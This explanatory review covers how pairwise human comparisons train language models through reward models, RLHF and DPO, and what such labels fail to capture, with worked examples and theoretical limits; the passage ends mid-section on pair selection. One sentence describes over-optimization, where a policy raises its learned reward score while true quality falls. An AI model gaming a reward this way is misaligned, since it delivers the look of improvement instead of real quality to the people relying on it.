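# Alternatives to Pairwise Comparisons for Training AI on Human Demonstrations and Preferences

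## How pairwise comparisons are used to train a model

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The model learns a great deal this way, but it does not consistently answer requests well. Developers then train it to do so in a second phase, called post-training. Some of the data for that phase comes from people, usually as pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one.

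A pairwise label takes seconds to give, but it omits how much better the winner is, why it is better, and what a good answer would have been. Researchers have therefore tried many other ways of turning human time into training data. Most of these change one part of the standard method and make sense only to a reader who knows that method.

Suppose a user types: *Write an email to my landlord. The heating has been off since Monday and I need it fixed this week.* The model produces two replies. Reply A is three polite sentences long and includes both the day the heating failed and the deadline. Reply B is just as polite but longer, and it omits the deadline.

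The model under training is called the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, this rule gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of an email is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A *demonstration* is an email that a person writes in response to the same request. The label "A is better than B" is a *pairwise comparison*. A *reward model*, trained on such labels, takes a prompt and a response and returns one number.

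### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

The version of the training sequence that became canonical is the one that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used at OpenAI to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. It begins with people writing demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the demonstration dataset covered about 13,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the policy to make those demonstrations more probable, by minimizing

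$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the dataset. For the landlord request, this raises the probability of each token in the person's email, given the tokens before it.

Imitation improves a model a fair amount. Labelers preferred the fine-tuned GPT-3 to the original, even when the original had a carefully chosen prompt. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) identifies three problems with the imitation loss. It does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym. It raises the probability of every demonstration in the dataset, including the bad ones. And when the model writes its own text, it can encounter situations that the demonstrations never covered.

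### From comparisons to a score

The second step works on the model's own output. The fine-tuned policy writes replies A and B, and a labeler marks A. Learning from such marks takes an assumption about how they arise, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

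$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the probability that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. A gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary and developers fix it by convention. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo points estimating the chance that one beats the other.

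Nobody observes the hidden scores. The reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, estimates them by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Take a reward model that currently puts A one point above B. If the labeler chose A, the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and training widens the gap a little. If the labeler chose B, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training pulls the two scores toward each other with nearly three times the force. In practice the reward model is the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number.

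Labels of this kind are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues collected them on about 33,000 prompts by splitting labelers' rankings of four to nine responses into pairs, and any two labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if every pair had a gap of 1, two people choosing independently would agree only about 61% of the time ($0.73^2 + 0.27^2 \approx 0.61$), so many of the real gaps must have been wider. Reward models trained on some of the labelers' choices predicted those labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining labelers' choices with 69.6%.

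The Bradley-Terry formula does not account for some labeling errors. Under it, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between the two options' scores grows, but a tired labeler can click the wrong button even on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the predicted probability of picking the higher-scoring option never exceeds 0.95.

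### From a score to a policy

In the third step the policy learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This is the reinforcement learning in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, and no person takes part in it. The InstructGPT team's dataset for this step consisted of 31,000 prompts with no labels. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm (in the early work usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts probability toward responses that scored well. The objective is

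$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how differently two policies spread their probability over possible responses, and it is zero when they are identical. $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

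The penalty for a single response is $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, making reply A ten times as likely as it was under the reference model gives a penalty of $0.1 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.23$, well under the one point by which A outscores B. Making A a million times as likely raises the penalty to 1.38, which exceeds that one-point advantage.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The scores mean little for outputs far from these, and the policy can run into over-optimization, where the learned score keeps rising while the true quality falls. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early application of this recipe to pretrained language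 models. Its labelers judged only the style of a passage, and the team also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The summarization work is a fairly clean test of what comparisons add to demonstrations. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained on demonstrations alone, the figure was 43%. Part of that advantage comes from length, because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length accounted for about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training.

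### Direct preference optimization

RLHF means running several models at once and sampling from the policy throughout training, which is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the same comparisons with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact about the objective above. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes it is

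$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score, and rescales so that everything sums to one. The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which is far too costly to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives

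$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for A and for B, since both answer the same prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their scores, so the term cancels and the troublesome sum disappears. With the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one, what remains is a score that the policy itself implies:

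$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Putting this score into the reward-model loss produces the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The policy now also serves as its own reward model. Its implied score $s_\theta$ for a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that response and the reference policy's. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so both emails have an implied score of 0 and the predicted preference is 0.50. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the predicted preference to 0.73 requires a score gap of 1, which means the odds of A against B must grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Because an email has many tokens, a small change to each is enough. If B's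 probability stays the same, making each of 100 tokens in reply A about 10% likelier produces this increase.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. It gives more weight to pairs that the implied scores put in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better on controlling sentiment, summarization and single-turn dialogue. People still only mark which response in each pair they prefer.

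### What becomes of the demonstrations

This sequence trains on the demonstrations only in the first step. Neither the reward-model loss nor the DPO loss includes them. The zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores to give their demonstrations an average of 0. The KL penalty also ties the final policy loosely to the demonstrations, because the reference policy learned from them. But the email that a person wrote to the landlord is never compared with replies A and B, although it may well be better than both.

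Some early projects also included human examples in the preference data. Stiennon and colleagues included the original human summaries among those that labelers compared. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes how Borja Ibarz and colleagues, working on video games in 2018, added human play to the preference data and assumed that it was always better than the agent's own.

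### Why comparisons became the standard

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip showed better behavior. Answers took three to five seconds on average. With about 900 answers, given in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright. People can easily recognize a backflip, even though it would have been hard to write a formula that rewards one or to demonstrate one in that robot's body.

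They preferred comparisons to numerical scores mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. Scores are consistent only if every labeler uses the same scale for every item, whereas a comparison requires only the two items on the screen. Ziegler and colleagues had the same experience with text. They report in a footnote that comparisons were "almost as useful" as absolute numbers in tests on synthetic tasks.

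The 2017 paper also tested whether comparisons are easier for the model to learn from, replacing the human with a program that knew the true reward and could report it exactly. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting rewards, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size. On the Atari games, where the team had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better. The statistical advantage of comparisons therefore depends on the task. The claim about human consistency was a more important reason for choosing comparisons, but in these papers it is based on the researchers' reported experience rather than a published measurement.

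The argument for using comparisons instead of demonstrations is that they take less effort. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the core intuition that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write the good one. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert calls the pairwise format "a convention, not a law."

Pairwise comparisons have remained in use while the training around them has changed. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the path from InstructGPT's three steps to open recipes of 2024 that ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. By 2026, many developers were training separate specialist models and merging them into one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three sources of reward now in use: human feedback, checkable answers,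 and written grading criteria. Comparisons are still used for tasks with no right answer to check, such as writing an email to a landlord.

A labeler who has just read both emails could supply more than a mark beside A:

- a strength: A is much better than B, or only slightly (developers often collect this and then reduce it to a plain win before training)
- a score for one email on its own, such as 6 out of 7
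- a criterion, for instance that the email must state the deadline
- a correction, which here would be reply B with the missing sentence put in
- a demonstration, the email the labeler would have sent
- a sentence of advice: "Tell him when you need it done."

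## What a comparison leaves out

Critics make two separate complaints about pairwise labels. One is that each label carries little information, which a developer can make up for by buying more labels. The other is that pairwise labels omit some information, however many labels people give.

### How many bits a label carries

A label with two possible values carries at most one bit, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. Mistakes reduce this. Any two of Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed about 73% of the time. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each labeler misses it with the same probability $e$, and that their mistakes are independent. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

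$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.73$$

which gives $e \approx 0.16$. The information left in each label is

$$1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

or about 0.36 bits. Experts comparing research reports did no better. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 labeled each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. By the same arithmetic each expert erred on about 17% of pairs, which leaves 0.34 bits.

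Real pairs vary in difficulty. In the most extreme case, 46% of pairs would be obvious to everyone and the other 54% pure guesswork, which would also produce 73% agreement. The average would then be 0.46 bits per pair, provided the learner can tell which pairs were obvious. Shared mistakes lower the estimate, because two labelers who both wrongly choose an email because it is longer still count as agreeing.

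Some of the noise comes from people answering the same comparison differently at different times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first said "much better" and 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had said "slightly better". Bradley-Terry predicts a difference in this direction, but the counts are too small to rule out chance.

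More labels reduce this kind of loss. If three labelers err independently, each 16% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 7% of the time.

A demonstration contains far more bits than a comparison label. If each of the 100 tokens in a person's email to the landlord is about as hard for the model to predict as a coin toss, the email holds 100 bits, nearly 280 times as many as one label. Most of those bits go to the greeting, the order of the sentences and the choice between "broken" and "not working". A few concern the deadline, and the SFT loss gives them no extra weight. A comparison label holds only a fraction of a bit, but all of it is about which of two replies a person liked better. The number of bits therefore limits how fast a model can learn from labels, but it cannot show which kind of data is more useful.

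### The exchange rate between prompts

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that same-prompt comparisons can leave out information a developer needs, even with unlimited labels. In the paper's setting, a developer must choose from a restricted set of models, because a network has finite capacity and training keeps it close to its starting point. A model that is better on one prompt may therefore be worse on another.

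Their example has three prompts. Model 1 corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100. Model 2 leaves the error in and slightly improves the other two answers, each improvement worth 0.2. Labelers prefer Model 2 on two of the three prompts, although Model 1 is better by 99.6 in total. If the medical correction had been worth only 0.1, Model 2 would be the better model, but every label would be the same.

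The general proof has the same shape. If a developer's preferences over models satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, they can be written as a sum over prompts and responses:

$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Suppose two models differ only on prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$, with the first model better on $x_1$ and the second better on $x_2$. Two developers agree about which response is better on every prompt, but one prefers the first model because she cares more about $x_1$, and the other prefers the second because he cares more about $x_2$. Their labelers would produce identical datasets, so a deterministic algorithm would return the same model to both developers, and one of them would get the wrong model. An algorithm that chose between the models at random would be wrong half the time for each developer.

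Whitfill and Slocum also show that adding a constant to all the scores on one prompt doesn't change which model is best. Multiplying those scores by ten may change it, even though every comparison on that prompt comes out the same. Labels that only compare responses to the same prompt therefore don't show how much improvement on one prompt would make up for a given loss on another.

None of this would matter if a model could give its best response to every prompt, because nobody would have to trade one prompt against another. Whitfill and Slocum offer evidence that trade-offs do occur. They tracked 100 held-out examples through a DPO run, and 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start. This is suggestive, but overfitting can also raise losses on held-out examples, even when the model faces no trade-off.

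### Prompts as voters

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) use voting theory to work out how bad the wrong choice can be. They assume a labeler who never makes a mistake and will compare as many new responses as the developer wants. They treat post-training as deciding which of the model's existing strategies it should apply to which prompts. One strategy might be to answer directly, and another to check each step and go back when something looks wrong. The model cannot recognize the ideal strategy for every prompt, so it has to use the same one for many of them.

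That resembles an election in which the prompts are the voters and the strategies are the candidates. For each prompt, the strategies rank in order of how good a response they lead to. Earlier work by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that RLHF then behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. This happens because a single Bradley-Terry score per strategy orders the strategies by the share of comparisons they win.

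Zhao and colleagues give an example with three prompts that the model cannot tell apart. With illustrative values filled in, it looks like this (Borda points in parentheses):

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 (2) | 0 (0) | 0.9 (1) |
| Prompt 2 | 1 (2) | 0 (0) | 0.9 (1) |
| Prompt 3 | 0 (0) | 1 (2) | 0.9 (1) |
| Total | 2 (4) | 1 (2) | 2.7 (3) |

Strategy C is nearly the best on every prompt and has the highest total, but it never comes first, and RLHF picks A. A voting rule that favored compromises would not solve the problem, because it would still pick C if each 0.9 were 0.1. The rankings would be the same, but C's total would be 0.3, the lowest of the three.

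They then prove a lower bound for every algorithm that learns from rankings. If a pretrained model has $m$ strategies, and there are many more possible prompts than strategies or internal representations, then for some objective the best reachable model outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$.

A simplified case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the model cannot tell any prompts apart and has 100 strategies. The prompts fall into ten equal groups, each with a different top-ranked strategy, and every prompt's ranking lists the remaining strategies in a fixed order. The algorithm receives these rankings and outputs a mixture of strategies. At least one of the ten top-ranked strategies, say strategy 7, must get a probability of 10% or less.

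The rankings do not determine how much each strategy is worth. On prompts in group 7, strategy 7 could be worth almost 1 and every other strategy almost 0. On all other prompts, every strategy could be worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the order. Always using strategy 7 would then yield an average value of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$ per prompt. The trained model yields at most about $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019$, nearly six times less. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about 51. The full proof adds a counting argument showing that a model with limited internal representations cannot sort the groups well enough to avoid this shortfall.

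This is a worst case, in which the objective is chosen to make the algorithm do badly after its choice is fixed, so it doesn't estimate the loss in an ordinary training run. In practice, it matters more which strategies tend to lose comparisons. A habit that makes nine answers out of ten slightly worse and the tenth much better will lose 90% of its comparisons. But if it lowers an answer's value by 0.05 when it is unnecessary and raises it by 1 when it is needed, the net gain over ten prompts is 0.55.

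Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking, in which a model rechecks its work and tries again, is a habit of this kind. Most of the backtracking they examined in responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 served no purpose. They interpret it as a general caution that the model learned because it cannot predict when caution will help. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they then paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that did not. The labeler preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, both when given the instructions OpenAI wrote for its InstructGPT labelers and when simply asked to pick the better response.

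The test used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, as the labeler instead of a person. Because both answers in each pair were correct, the test measured only the downside of backtracking. Pairs in which backtracking prevented a wrong answer would count in its favor. Whether training suppresses backtracking depends on how often such pairs occur in a real dataset, which the experiment did not measure.

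The same paper offers two remedies. Labelers could declare a tie unless one response is significantly better, but this works only where success is nearly yes-or-no. They could also supply a few numerical judgments alongside the rankings. A known result in voting theory shows that on the order of $(\log m)^2$ such judgments are enough to reduce the loss to a constant factor.

### Whether labeling noise reveals the size of a gap

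Both impossibility results assume that every label correctly identifies the better response. If people instead make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality between two responses is wider, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, we can infer the size of the gap from how often they err.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works this out for comparisons between sequences of actions. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while unlimited comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise also reveal how far apart they are. In the medical example, a gap of 0.2 would give a 55% preference and a gap of 100 would give a nearly unanimous one, so the two imaginary developers would no longer produce the same data. Skalse and colleagues caution that learning the size of the gaps this way depends heavily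 on the exact form of the noise and on having infinite data.

Whitfill and Slocum anticipate this reply and object that most preference datasets contain each pair only once, so no one can observe how often people would choose A over B. The objection seems weaker than they suggest. A reward model pools information from similar pairs, so judgments of a thousand different emails, each compared with and without a deadline, can substitute for a thousand judgments of one pair. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) proved that the fitted reward converges to the true one, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that labels follow Bradley-Terry and that the true reward varies smoothly with the model's numerical representation of the text.

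Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that how often people choose a response may reflect how easy the difference is to see, which need not match how much it matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate medical information to dangerous misinformation, so Bradley-Terry assigns the two improvements about the same size. Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay data, covered in a later section, test this more directly.

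Comparisons measure large reward gaps poorly even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. A gap of 10 produces about one wrong choice in 22,000, and a gap of 100 produces practically none, so no realistic dataset could distinguish the two.

The form of the noise matters too. Zhao and colleagues consider a version where the chance of choosing A is $u_A/(u_A+u_B)$, which uses the values themselves instead of their exponentials. Multiplying every value on one prompt by ten doesn't change these chances, so the exchange rate is lost again. They prove that the worst-case loss for this version grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

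Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that as choices become perfectly reliable, they stop revealing how strong a preference is. Efforts to improve label quality, such as better instructions, more careful labelers and majority votes, make the order of the options more certain but also remove the inconsistency that the Bradley-Terry model uses to infer the size of the gap between them.

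### What a fitted score recovers

If labels do not follow Bradley-Terry, training still produces scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, asked what those scores represent. They start from what the data do contain, which is the probability, for each prompt and each pair that occurs, that one response beats the other. Bradley-Terry can represent these probabilities exactly when the odds factor into one positive number per response:

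$$\frac{P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x)}{P(y' \text{ beats } y \mid x)} = \frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')}$$

If reply A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, scores that fit both pairs imply that A beats C at 6 to 1. If people prefer A to C by only 2 to 1, no set of scores fits all three pairs.

When the odds do not factor, training converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real probabilities. Closeness is measured by average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Two teams could therefore survey people with identical preferences and get different scores because they asked about different pairs.

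Pukdee and colleagues checked this on synthetic data with up to 131,072 comparisons. When the data followed the Bradley-Terry model, the average error in predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points as the data grew. When the data were designed to violate the model, the error fell from 10.2 to 6.6 points. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so the larger remaining error in the second case came mostly from assuming Bradley-Terry.

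The paper also shows that Bradley-Terry is guaranteed to fit if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come from two independent sources. That condition fails when the winner is an edited version of the loser, as when a labeler adds the missing deadline to reply B. A misfit is then more likely but not certain, because the odds can still factor when the two responses are related.

With limited data, the accuracy of the scores depends on the margin, meaning how far apart the true scores are, and on connectivity, which is roughly how well the compared pairs cover the differences that will matter later. Pukdee and colleagues trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four models on one of the datasets, the general-purpose UltraFeedback. Two datasets with many safety-related comparisons gave accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. A third,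 SHP, had smaller margins but much higher connectivity to the test data, and gave 78.4%. UltraFeedback's own training pairs gave 82.2%. Four datasets are a small sample, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on its own data, but the results suggest that the choice of pairs matters.

These recovery results concern how well a model predicts choices. Even a model that predicted every same-prompt choice perfectly would lack the exchange rate, unless the frequency of a choice happened to measure its importance.

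### When labelers disagree

The discussion so far has assumed a single set of preferences, but real labels come from many people, and developers usually fit one reward model to all of them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much worse this can make the result. In its model, each user has a private value between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses according to Bradley-Terry, with each gap in value multiplied by a constant $c$. A larger $c$ makes users' choices more consistent.

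*Distortion* is the average value of the best possible policy divided by the average value of the trained policy, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 5 means that users in that population get, on average, a fifth of the value they could have had.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-c}}{1-e^{-c}}$$

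when there are many possible responses, even with infinitely many users. The proof sets an intense minority against a nearly indifferent majority. Take $c = 10$. About 4.8% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The minority chooses the special response almost every time, and the majority rejects it 52.5% of the time. Across the population this cancels out, and every possible comparison splits 50–50. The special response is worth 0.048 on average and each of the others 0.0095, a factor of five, and the data contain no trace of it.

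Each user casts one vote, which limits how much an intense preference can shift the totals. Faint preferences do not reach that limit, and many of them together can balance a few intense ones.

The size of the problem depends on $c$. At $c = 1$, where even the strongest possible preference shows up in only 73% of choices, the bound is 1.08. Without a KL penalty, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about $c$ when $c$ is large, which is about twice the bound. When RLHF must also stay close to a reference policy, its worst-case distortion can grow exponentially in $c$, because the comparisons may mostly involve responses that the policy rarely gives. DPO behaves the same way in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted alternative beats on average, attains the bound exactly.

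More answers from each person could help. If a developer could ask one user about the same pairs many times, Bradley-Terry would recover that user's values, and the distortion would disappear. Gölz and colleagues also prove the bound for two or more comparisons per user, but only for methods that meet a mild fairness condition, as RLHF does. A more elaborate method might use the pattern in each person's answers to find the minority.

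The loss can be much smaller on real ratings than in these worst cases. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08.

### Gambles and comparisons across prompts

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem applies only to comparisons between responses to the same prompt, although they present it as a limit of ordinal data in general. A developer could instead ask a labeler to choose between two changes to the model. One would certainly correct the spelling in a letter, and the other would correct the dangerous medical answer with probability $p$ and otherwise do nothing. If the corrections are worth 0.2 and 100, the labeler should be indifferent at $p = 0.2/100 = 0.002$. By varying $p$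 and recording only which change people prefer, the developer could find the relative value of the two corrections.

This is an old idea from economics, and Skalse and colleagues include a version of it in their results. Choices between gambles over whole sequences of actions determine the value of each sequence, apart from the zero point and unit of the scale. For language models, the gambles have to involve more than one prompt, because the two developers in the impossibility proof can agree on every gamble within a single prompt (such as a choice between reply A for certain and a coin toss between reply B and a third reply) and still disagree about which model is best. Whitfill and Slocum mention choices between gambles as a subject for future work. One practical obstacle is that people are bad at judging probabilities as small as 0.002.

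Labelers could also directly compare responses to different prompts. Suppose a labeler ranks the correct medical answer first, then the well-spelled letter, then the misspelled letter, and the dangerous medical answer last. Both letters fall between the two medical answers, so the gap between the medical answers must be larger than the gap between the letters. This works only if people can place such different things on one scale. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) states this assumption explicitly and warns that a reward learned on one prompt may not carry over to another.

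Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt labels, which compare responses to different prompts, with six language models on two datasets. With 40,000 labels each, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so fewer of the labels were wrong. The advantage was large when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality, and it shrank when they differed widely. But the labels came from another reward model, which scores every response on a single scale, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can compare responses across prompts. Sun and colleagues also evaluated the reward models by having them choose the best of many responses to one prompt, which doesn't require comparing quality across prompts.

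## Choosing better pairs and ranking groups of responses

Developers could learn more from pairwise labels by choosing the pairs more carefully. A labeler who compares a good email with gibberish tells the developer almost nothing. Better pairing could greatly reduce the number of labels a developer has to buy, but it can't show how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another.

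*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for keeping comparisons. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter model on fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Their system updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts, so the comparisons always involve the current policy's responses. It also uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare, and adds a small positive constant to every training signal to keep the policy from collapsing. The tenfold reduction comes from all of these changes together, not only from the choice of pairs. The experiments used a larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, in place of people. It chose the preferred response in every comparison and also judged the finished models.

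### What makes a pair informative

Statisticians use *Fisher information* to measure how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity. Here the unknown is the gap $d$ between two responses' scores, and the observation is a label $y$, which is 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. With $p = \sigma(d)$, the log-likelihood of the label is

$$\ell(d) = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Its slope with respect to $d$ is $y - p$, and its second derivative is $-p(1-p)$. Fisher information is the average of the second derivative with the sign reversed:

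$$I(d) = p(1-p)$$

The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the two responses are evenly matched ($p = 0.5$), 0.20 when the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 0.01 when it wins 99% of the time. An unbiased estimate of the gap from $n$ labels has a standard error of at least $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. A standard error of 0.2 therefore requires at least 100 labels for an evenly matched pair and about 2,500 for a pair in which the better response wins 99% of the time.

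A label on one pair also helps a reward model to score other pairs. The lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give a selection rule that takes this into account:

$$\text{gain} = \log\big(1 + p(1-p)\,x^\top \Sigma\, x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the difference between the two responses' numerical features, and $\Sigma$ describes the model's remaining uncertainty about the value of each feature. Once the model has learned the value of stating a deadline, two emails that differ only in the deadline get a low gain, and the rule selects other pairs.

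Choosing pairs this way dates back to the start of RLHF. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes.

### Swiss InfoGain

In a Swiss chess tournament, each player's next opponent is someone with a similar score. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapted this format to preference labels and called their version Swiss InfoGain. It works as follows:

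1. Every item starts with the same Elo rating of 1,000, so the first pairs are random.
2. After a comparison, each item's rating changes by $K(S - E)$, where $S$ is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss), $E$ is the result that the ratings predicted, and $K$ limits the size of the change.
3. The program computes $p(1-p)$ for the possible pairs from the current ratings and gives priority to the pairs with the highest values.
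4. It discards pairs whose outcome it can already predict, and it stops when no informative pairs remain.

An ordinary Swiss tournament pairs only items with similar ratings, but the new rule is less strict about this in the early rounds. If $K$ is 32, the first round's winners move to 1,016 and its losers to 984. A winner should then beat a loser about 55% of the time, so pairing them has a value of 0.248, compared with 0.25 for pairing two winners. The program can therefore mix the two groups with almost no loss of value while the ratings are still unreliable.

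Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos compared eight methods on 100 items with known values, drawn from a normal distribution. A simulated labeler judged the pairs and sometimes made mistakes or declared a tie. They scored each method by how closely its estimated values correlated with the true ones. The methods included a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs, Elo ratings from random pairs, an ordinary Swiss tournament, and Borda counts, which here means counting each item's wins. Two of the methods used a round-robin, which compares every item with every other and takes 4,950 comparisons. The others used about 550.

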